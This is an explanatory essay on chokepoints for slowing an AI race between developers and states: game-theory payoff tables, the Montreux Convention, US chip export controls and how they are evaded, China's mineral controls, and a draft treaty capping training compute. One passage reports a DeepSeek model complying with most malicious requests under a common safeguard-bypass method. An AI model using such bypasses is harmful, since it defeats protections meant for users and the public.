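# Physical and institutional chokepoints for limiting escalation between rival AI developers

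## Why AI rivals escalate and what a chokepoint could do about it

In AI governance, a chokepoint is something that every competing developer needs and that somebody can limit or cut off. The supply of advanced chips may be one, and a compulsory test before a company releases a model could be another. Interest in chokepoints grew out of a worry that developers themselves have voiced. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that AI companies must improve their systems more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

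Anthropic has said that a pause by one laboratory would change "who the front-runner is" and achieve little else (cited in Downes, 2026, a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, making the same argument about states, that a one-sided American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". So each competitor keeps moving, and the race escalates because each move gives the others a reason to answer with a larger or riskier one.

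Developers build a model by training, in which a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, using a very large body of data. Running the finished model is called inference. Both take compute, or computing power, which comes from specialised chips in data centres. The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Laws have used thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the lower of which is ten trillion trillion operations. Frontier developers are companies and state programmes working at or near the highest current capability.

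Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. In full recursive self-improvement, no human takes part. Amodei said on 30 November 2026 that models cannot yet build their successors unaided but could become able to "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A developer that expects a lead to compound in this way has another reason not to come second.

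### The race as a table

Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold to a pace they think is safe, without seeing the other's decision. The payoffs below are invented, and only their order matters. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A gets 3 by holding and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding and 1 by racing. A therefore races in either case. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by holding. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides racing is its only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side can gain by changing course alone. Promises do not help, because A does better by racing even when it fully believes that B will hold.

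*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses while its rival continues immediately loses security. The conclusion follows from the formula, but the formula has no term for a disaster that strikes both sides, so racing comes out ahead by construction.

The payoff of 4 for racing alone looks doubtful once such a disaster is included again, because a developer that hurries may lose control of what it builds and never enjoy its winnings. Racing alone is then worth less, perhaps 2.

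| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A's best choice depends on B. If B holds, A gets 3 by holding and 2 by racing, so it holds. If B races, A still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding, so it races. Both holding and both racing are therefore equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A should hold if it thinks B is more likely than not to hold. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a race to superintelligence in these terms, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the same structure, with payoffs of 5 for joint restraint, 3 for racing alone and 0 for holding alone.

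The two camps therefore disagree largely about how dangerous the racers themselves believe racing to be. Fudenberg and Koh vary that danger in a model where two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research moves forward at its own fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety, both firms face some chance of a disaster that ends their profits for good. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium. At middling risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, much as in the trust dilemma, and at high risk only pacing is.

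The states' relative positions also matter, which a symmetrical table cannot show. Roussel and colleagues, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, find that racing is hardest to avoid when two states are nearly level. They also describe a case in which the leading state would gladly pause, but the trailing state sees its only opening and speeds up.

Rivals can also both be better off racing if the risk of ruin is low enough. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both choose the unsafe option and only 1 each if both play safe. This becomes a dilemma because unsafe play builds up a risk of ruin. Over a whole game, players who both always play safe expect 59 points each, while players who both always play unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. The two payoffs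 are equal when the risk of ruin is about 13 per cent. Below that, mutual restraint leaves both players worse off, and the case for a chokepoint would have to rest on harm to other people.

A chokepoint changes the payoffs for racing alone. If it binds A and B equally, neither can race while the other holds back, so they must choose between holding back together for 3 each and racing together for 1 each. An imperfect chokepoint can still be useful, because it only has to lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to below 3 to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. If the players are already in a trust dilemma, the chokepoint has the easier task of giving each side grounds to believe that the other is holding back.

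### What counts as a chokepoint

A passage works as a chokepoint to the extent that it meets four tests:

1. Every competitor needs it. Otherwise the gate holds back some and lets the rest run ahead.
2. Few parties control it. With hundreds of suppliers, the passage stays open as long as one of them will sell.
3. Someone can observe what passes. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain the longer a firm can hide its internal capabilities, since a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds.
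4. Going around it is slow or costly, so that evasion gains a competitor little or comes to light in time.

Three other instruments resemble chokepoints but work differently. A tripwire is a signal that triggers a response without blocking development. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, models above 10^25 FLOP face stricter requirements, but developers may keep building them (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*). The article gives the unit as operations per second, which measures a chip's speed, but the threshold counts total operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, set a similar threshold at 10^26 and asked developers above it to report their plans.

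A norm is a shared expectation, and only concern for reputation keeps a party from breaking it. The taboo on chemical weapons is the standard example. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, doubts that a similar taboo could form around AI soon, because leading in AI brings prestige, while chemical weapons bring disgrace. A threat promises harm to a rival that goes too far. Some strategists propose that the United States and China deter each other by threatening to sabotage data centres. The threatened rival can still proceed, and has to guess whether the threat is real.

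A gate is the rule or device at a chokepoint that decides what may pass, and there are four main kinds. A cap sets a limit, for instance on the FLOP used in a training run. A delay makes everyone wait. Anthropic has adopted a delay of 14 days between finishing a new frontier model and using it to improve the next, and The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. A test makes passage depend on a result, such as an outside assessment of whether a model is dangerous. A veto lets someone refuse outright. Real proposals mix these gates. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes Amodei's plan for legislation, which combines compulsory testing, a waiting period and an official power to block training or release. Representative Greg Casar wants to go further, with what amounts to a cap on capability with no exceptions. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic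 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he wants to ban systems "too powerful for humans to control".

Who controls the chokepoint matters just as much. If one rival controls it, it slows the other side and may tempt the controlling side to race ahead while its rival is held back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's support for one such policy, restricting sales of advanced chips to China, alongside his call for pacing. All rivals can instead control the chokepoint jointly, in which case any of them may be able to block the others. Or they can give control to a third party, a regulator for companies or an international body for states, if they trust it.

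### The Turkish Straits

The Montreux Convention of 1936 shows how a gate of this sort works over decades. It makes Turkey the gatekeeper of the Dardanelles, the Sea of Marmara and the Bosphorus, which together form the only sea route between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Merchant ships pass freely in peacetime. For warships, the text (Centre for International Law, *1936 Convention Regarding the Regime of the Straits*, 2019) contains every sort of gate described above.

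The caps are the best-known part. At most nine foreign warships may be in transit at once, and their total tonnage may not exceed 15,000 tons, with a few exceptions. States without a Black Sea coast may keep a combined total of at most 30,000 tons of warships there, and no ship may stay longer than 21 days. If the strongest Black Sea fleet grows by at least 10,000 tons over its 1936 size, that combined limit rises by the same amount, to a maximum of 45,000 tons. This lets outside states respond to a build-up, but only within that maximum. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs now gives the limit as 45,000 tons, with 30,000 for any single state.

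Navies must also give eight days' notice, preferably fifteen if they come from outside the Black Sea, which creates a delay. Their ships must be of a permitted type, a simple test that excludes aircraft carriers. Turkey also has a veto. When it is at war, or believes that war is imminent, it may decide on foreign warships as it sees fit. When others are at war and Turkey is neutral, Article 19 bars the belligerents' warships, with a few exceptions, such as those returning to base. Turkey relied on that article to close the Straits after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to the Russian broadcaster TV Centre's *Турция опровергла открытие черноморских проливов для военных кораблей* (2026).

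The Straits do very well on control and observation. One state holds both shores, and a warship in a narrow channel is hard to miss. Commanders must also report the exact composition of their force to a signal station, and submarines must travel by day and on the surface. The Straits are weaker on need. An outside navy has no other way into the Black Sea, but a state with ports there can already have a fleet inside. Controlling entry does little to restrain that fleet, and the tonnage and 21-day limits do not apply to it.

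Limits on warships passing through the Turkish straits have proved easier to evade than the geography suggests. From the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union classified its smaller carriers as "aircraft-carrying cruisers" to avoid the ban on aircraft carriers, according to World Politics Review's *Global Insider*. Newer weapons do not need to pass through the straits. Attackers struck more than 570 ships in the Black Sea in 2026 and killed at least 40 sailors, according to LB.ua's *Туреччина зберігатиме обмеження на прохід військових кораблів через протоки до завершення війни* (2026), published in late October. The dangers to shipping that Turkey's defence minister listed that month were drifting mines and unmanned boats, which tonnage limits were not written to stop.

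Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye says strict Montreux implementation contained Russia-Ukraine war* reports that the same minister, Yaşar Güler, credits strict application of the convention with keeping the war from spreading. That is plausible, but he speaks for the country that controls the Straits, and nobody can observe the war that would have followed with the Straits open. Turkey is not a disinterested party either. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye ensures smooth passage to Black Sea amid Russia-Ukraine war* notes that it has stayed out of Western sanctions on Russia while supplying arms to Ukraine. Still, the convention turned 90 in July 2026 and remains in force, so it seems that such an arrangement can last without a strictly neutral country in control.

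### Between the chip factory and the released model

An AI model needs data, algorithms and compute, and of these, compute looks most like a chokepoint. Data and algorithms travel as files, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them instantly, as Dasdan points out. Chips are physical objects, and very few firms operate at some stages of their supply chain. A gatekeeper could therefore act at the factory, at the border when chips are sold abroad, or at the data centre, where cloud companies that rent out computing power can check who their customers are. Bernabei and colleagues add the chip itself, whose built-in software might one day report whether a training run has passed a set size. Later chokepoints would be institutional, requiring a developer to get permission to begin training, to use a new model inside the company, to let it work on its successor, and to release it. Amodei's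 proposals place requirements at all four points. But a developer with enough chips can physically take any of these steps without permission, so institutional chokepoints have to be created by a law or an agreement and depend on how well it is enforced.

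## One side holds the gate through export controls on chips

States already use the supply of advanced chips as an AI chokepoint against each other. The United States and its allies make nearly all the chips that developers use to train frontier models, and American law lets the US government decide how many may go to China. Supporters of a strict policy want to deny China the best chips, build a long lead and use part of that lead to work on safety.

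Amodei is a leading supporter of export controls. In September he urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" and to crack down on chip smuggling, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He also makes the controls a condition of cooperation with Beijing, and in November he restated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the United States should pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

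On this argument, a lead gives a careful developer time to slow down. If American developers are 18 months ahead and spend 12 months on testing and alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), they still finish six months ahead. With a four-month lead, the same year of caution would leave them eight months behind. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei acknowledges that democracies' lead limits how far they can slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment.

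Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, makes the fullest case for this approach. The company believes the United States may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closes the gaps in its export controls. In a close race, it argues, companies would test models less before release and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead. The paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation as of 2025, and that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when a common method for getting round safeguards was used, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but they don't show that American developers would use a longer lead to be careful. Anthropic also competes with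 the companies that the policy would hold back.

### From chip design to data centre

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design AI chips but own no factories. A fabrication plant, or foundry, prints their circuits onto silicon in many layers. For the finest layers, it uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project the pattern with light of a very short wavelength. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can approach the same level of detail only by printing the same layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Packaging then joins the processor and memory in a single unit.

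| Stage | Main suppliers | What needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and AMD (United States); Google and Amazon design their own chips | Selling finished advanced chips to Chinese companies |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker | Exporting the machines to China |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), far ahead of Samsung (South Korea) | Making advanced chips for Chinese designers |
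| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Selling the most advanced memory stacks to China |
| Packaging | TSMC and specialist assembly companies | Shipping advanced chips to designers without approved status |

A rival could not replace these suppliers quickly. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that a few plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips and that new ways of making semiconductors have taken decades to mature. He also considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold, which favours controlling chips near the factory.

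In the United States, exporters of controlled items apply for a licence to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. The rules specify whether officials start from refusal or judge each case on its merits. The US extended this system to advanced chips and chipmaking tools for China in October 2022. The controls also cover some goods that foreign companies make with American technology, which is how they apply to a foundry in Taiwan. Since a foundry cannot easily tell what a customer will do with a chip, the rules presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip. A rule of November 2026 left foundries and packagers fewer ways to rebut that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients.

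Much of this chain lies outside the United States, so Washington depends on governments that may not share its aims. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay, says that Japan and the Netherlands joined the first controls unwillingly and were still resisting parts of them. A coalition of supplier states could apply the same licence terms, warn each other about suspicious buyers and develop alternative sources of minerals. Pax Silica is an American attempt to build such a coalition. Japan's ambassador and a senior American official signed its declaration on 11 December 2025, and The Standard's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* describes it as an agreement on economic security among partners in the AI economy. Each government still has to write and enforce its own export rules for the declaration to close any stage of the chain, and Washington was relaxing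 one of its rules that same month.

### What Washington let through

In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is now two generations behind Nvidia's best. BIS then replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review in January 2026. Under the new policy, described in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity that went to American customers, and a third party in the United States had to check the chips' performance and security.

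By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Barnett estimates that a frontier training run needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so the approved chips would have supplied at least eight runs at once. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that Tencent got permission to buy 150,000, although the Pentagon had listed it as linked to China's military since January 2025. The head of BIS had pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

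Far fewer chips reached mainland China, largely because Beijing held them back to make Chinese companies buy domestic processors. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from that generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November, the company announced without explanation that it had stopped shipping them. The licensing policy remains in place, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that older chips needed no further restrictions.

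The episode is awkward for supporters of export controls because the government that imposed the controls chose to allow the sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied hard for them. He resigned in November, and Trump helped secure his reinstatement on the 23rd, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). When one government controls exports, its trade deals and pressure from companies that lose money under the restrictions can weaken those restrictions.

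### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies could also use the best American chips without importing them, by renting computing time abroad. A 2023 BIS rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether renting out computing time counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the top importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from data centres rented abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggling. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* reports these estimates, which predate the latest rule.

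BIS restricted the renting of computing power to Chinese companies on 16 November 2026, in the same rule that tightened the terms for foundries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, a small fraction of what a frontier training run needs. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such a customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand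 or Brazil now need a licence too. Chinese companies may still rent computing power inside the United States.

The legal basis for restricting remote access to chips is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that computing services fell outside its regulations, and that it had supported a bill to extend its authority. A successful court challenge could reopen remote access. BIS must also identify who is behind each customer of a foreign data centre, which requires the operator to keep honest records. Host governments can help. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

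Smuggling usually involves intermediaries who buy chips for an apparently lawful customer and send them on. In the largest recent case that Anthropic cites, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. These are allegations, and they give little indication of how many shipments go unnoticed. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no formal record, which is one reason for proposals to make chips report their own location. Losing track of chips would also hurt any later agreement between the United States and China, since neither could show the other how much compute it had within its borders.

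### China's chips and its models

China's own industry is still far from replacing the chips that export controls block. According to Anthropic, Chinese chipmakers have no access to EUV machines and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Its paper cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which forecasts that Huawei will produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's output could rise even as that percentage falls, because Nvidia is growing so fast. The remaining weak points in the American controls are China's access to DUV machines and to maintenance for equipment its factories already own. Anthropic wants to restrict both further.

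Chinese executives have complained about the shortage. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In May 2025 a vice-president at Tencent's cloud unit called limited computing resources the most severe problem. Both men had an interest in easier access to chips, but their complaints suggest that the controls have some effect.

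Export controls have set back Chinese models much less than Chinese hardware. Anthropic puts the American lead in models at "at least several months" and calls the estimates uncertain. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Chinese models are just as capable by some measures. The gap is small partly because Chinese developers rent chips and partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lead of several months is too short to allow the year or two of caution that Amodei has in mind, so the controls would first have to widen it.

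### A gate that binds only the rival

Even with a long lead, the United States could still choose to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, export controls reduce what its rival can gain by racing but don't change what the United States can gain. The controls therefore give the United States the option of being careful but don't require it to be.

Trump keeps the most advanced chips from China, but he dismissed calls for his administration to slow AI development as part of a "SICK conspiracy", KPBS reports. American companies also compete with each other, so a lead over DeepSeek does not ease the pressure on Anthropic from OpenAI. Amodei proposes pairing chip controls with limits at home, including evaluators inside companies and rules on the pace of development. Those domestic limits still depend largely on voluntary commitments.

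The Cairo Review essay argues that controls aimed at one country also make conflict more likely. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to a decisive advantage with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan in a way it would not otherwise have considered. Either government might attack the other's data centres first. This fits the finding by Roussel and colleagues that a trailing state may speed up when it sees its only opening. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants. That reaction is untested because the lead has never been that large.

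The essay's claim that American policy had blocked progress on an international safety regime, and would continue to do so, has held up less well. In September 2026, with the main chip controls still in place, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This falls far short of a shared regime, but it shows that controls do not rule out all cooperation, although they do affect its tone. China's Foreign Ministry answered Amodei's September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

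### China's counter-gate

China has its own chokepoint in minerals. It produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited by The Straits Times. It also leads in germanium. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use these materials, and makers of missiles and drones need rare earths, metals that China also controls closely.

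The dispute began over chips. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials to the United States, in apparent retaliation for wider American restrictions on chip technology. In April 2025 it put export controls on seven rare earths after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In October it greatly widened those controls and added others on industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology.

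Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month and agreed to a truce. Washington lowered tariffs, and Beijing suspended its 2024 ban and its newest controls for a year. NDTV Profit describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off new technology restrictions as long as minerals kept flowing. The H200 decision followed within weeks. Nobody has shown that Washington made that decision in exchange for minerals, but the Chinese controls helped make it back down in the trade war.

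The truce came up for renewal in November 2026. On 9 November, China extended the pause on its newer rare-earth controls until 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. A week later, BIS issued its rule on rented chips. China's Commerce Ministry replied on the 17th that it would take countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, and on the 24th Beijing extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports until 27 January. The general licensing requirements and a ban on exports for American military use remain in force. On the 25th, Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20 per cent on China.

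### How defenders of the controls reply

Anthropic rejects the claim that the controls created China's drive for self-sufficiency, and Beijing did launch Made in China 2025 and its national chip fund years before 2022. But controls can still speed up that drive. Shares in SMIC, China's largest foundry, rose by as much as 9 per cent after the November rule as investors bet on more demand for domestic chips. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told NDTV Profit that China's priority is to wean itself off the United States within two to three years, and that its timeline has accelerated.

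Defenders of the controls also expect the advantage to compound. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that countries with more compute can run more of the experiments that lead to better methods, which makes the gap harder to close. On this view, the controls need to hold only through the next few years, when AI systems begin to do much of the research. By the time China succeeded in making its own chips, it would be too late.

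In November, a week after threatening countermeasures to the rule on rented chips, Beijing extended its suspension of restrictions on mineral exports. This is the defenders' best evidence on retaliation, but the extension was for only two months and came before anyone could know how strictly BIS would enforce the rule. Defenders can add that the United States is working to reduce its reliance on Chinese minerals. Trump claims that the country will have all the rare earths it needs in ten months. If the Cairo Review essay is right that rebuilding whole supply chains is long-term work, Western companies would need far longer than that to do it. Both Chinese suspensions will expire by the end of January 2027, one before and one after the public comment period on the American rule closes on January 19.

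## All sides accept a ceiling on training compute

A ceiling on training compute would bind every side, whereas export controls leave the side imposing them free to race. The most detailed version of this idea is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose postponing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to build it safely. They think this could take decades.

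They want the ceiling to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but other countries did not, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

### How much training the draft allows

The rules depend on the total FLOP of a training run:

| Type of run | Total FLOP | Rule |
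|---|---|---|
| Any training | Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| Any training | 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| New model | Above 10^24 | Illegal |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 | Illegal |

A developer planning a run in the monitored band would have to open its training code and data to review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology.

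By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, including V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore chose a level at which they expect models to be harmless, even if algorithms improve somewhat. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a precedent for limits below current levels by requiring the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

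People could keep using the older models that exceed the ceiling. Many of these have published weights, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP is meant to stop developers from improving them much further.

### Why the ceiling needs a limit on clusters

A run's total FLOP is the speed of its chips multiplied by the time they work, so a few chips can reach the same total as many if they run for longer. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format. If training uses 40 per cent of that speed, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so in one day a chip performs

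4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

Dividing 10^24 by this figure gives about 29,000 chip-days. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each threshold.

| H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

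Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, because they assume faster training. They use an 8-bit format, which doubles an H100's top speed, and assume that training runs at 50 per cent of that speed. Together these assumptions make each chip two and a half times as fast.

On either assumption, a training ceiling would have little effect if people could keep large clusters unregistered. The owner of 1,000 hidden chips could break it within a month, before inspectors knew the chips existed. The draft therefore requires owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a task or share a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second. This limit is far stricter than the November 2026 American rule on rented chips, which starts at about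 750 H100s.

A 16-chip limit hinders improving an old model much less than training a new one. An unregistered cluster of that size could put 10^23 FLOP into an existing model in six months, or in about ten weeks on the paper's assumptions. Scher and colleagues suggest the limit might have to fall to eight chips, which would double those times. But they expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, so a stricter limit would be harder to enforce.

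### Bringing chips into monitored data centres

Under the treaty's main text, each country has 120 days to find all its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. An appendix gives a more patient timetable:

- Day 1: clusters of more than 10,000 H100s
- Day 10: more than 1,000
- Day 100: more than 100
- Year 2: all remaining clusters of more than 16

The slower schedule seems more realistic, and it would still cover most of the world's AI chips early on, because relatively few data centres hold them. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters would move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

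Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips remain hidden, whatever their share of the total, so they reject the objection that new production will soon make old chips nearly irrelevant. They think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If just 1,000 of those chips, 1 per cent of the lower figure, stayed hidden in one cluster, the cluster's owner could reach the ceiling in a month.

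The treaty would control new chips through the same narrow supply chain that today's export controls rely on. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and plants that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could trade chips with each other but would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty, which would give those countries a reason to join.

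Companies could keep running existing models in the data centres. Inspectors would have to tell this apart from training, perhaps by limiting the speed of connections between chips, since training moves much more data between them. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

### Limiting research as well as chips

Under a compute cap, developers could still make models more capable by improving their algorithms. The draft therefore restricts research on training general-purpose AI, spreading a training run across scattered clusters, and designing or manufacturing better AI chips. Officials would decide which projects to monitor and which to ban, and members could not fund, teach or publish banned work. Training runs in the monitored compute range could use only approved techniques, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody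 had broken the research rules.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Governments could interview these people and track where they work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues admit that a project outside today's main approach might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Research is a much weaker chokepoint than chips because many people can do it and outsiders may see no sign of it.

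### Who decides and what happens to violators

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would act by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The head of that body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

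A country that suspected another of cheating would first ask it for an explanation. The other country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If doubts remained, the Council could order an inspection of the suspected site, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. If the Council found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

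As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or destroy equipment that somebody was using to develop superintelligence. That member would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and the other members would agree not to retaliate.

This procedure is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because the Council acts by consensus and either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites, or use force, which the draft allows without the Council's prior approval. A country could also leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government that had decided to race would be unlikely to give these up willingly.

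### Two other designs

Engineers could also build limits into the chips themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Compute Pause Button, many parts of which come from earlier work at MIRI. The most ambitious part is a tamper-proof processor that would sit beside each AI chip and count its operations. It would attach a receipt to each intermediate result, so that the receipts behind a finished model would add up to its total FLOP. The hardware would stop any run that was about to pass the limit. Such devices are probably several years away.

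An offline licence might be ready within a year. A chip's built-in software would allow a set number of operations, then shut the chip down or severely slow it until the owner obtained another licence. At the speed used above, a licence for 10^21 FLOP would last 29 days. But 1,000 chips with such licences could together complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, so the issuer would need to know which chips were working together. A well-funded developer might also tamper with the software or forge a licence.

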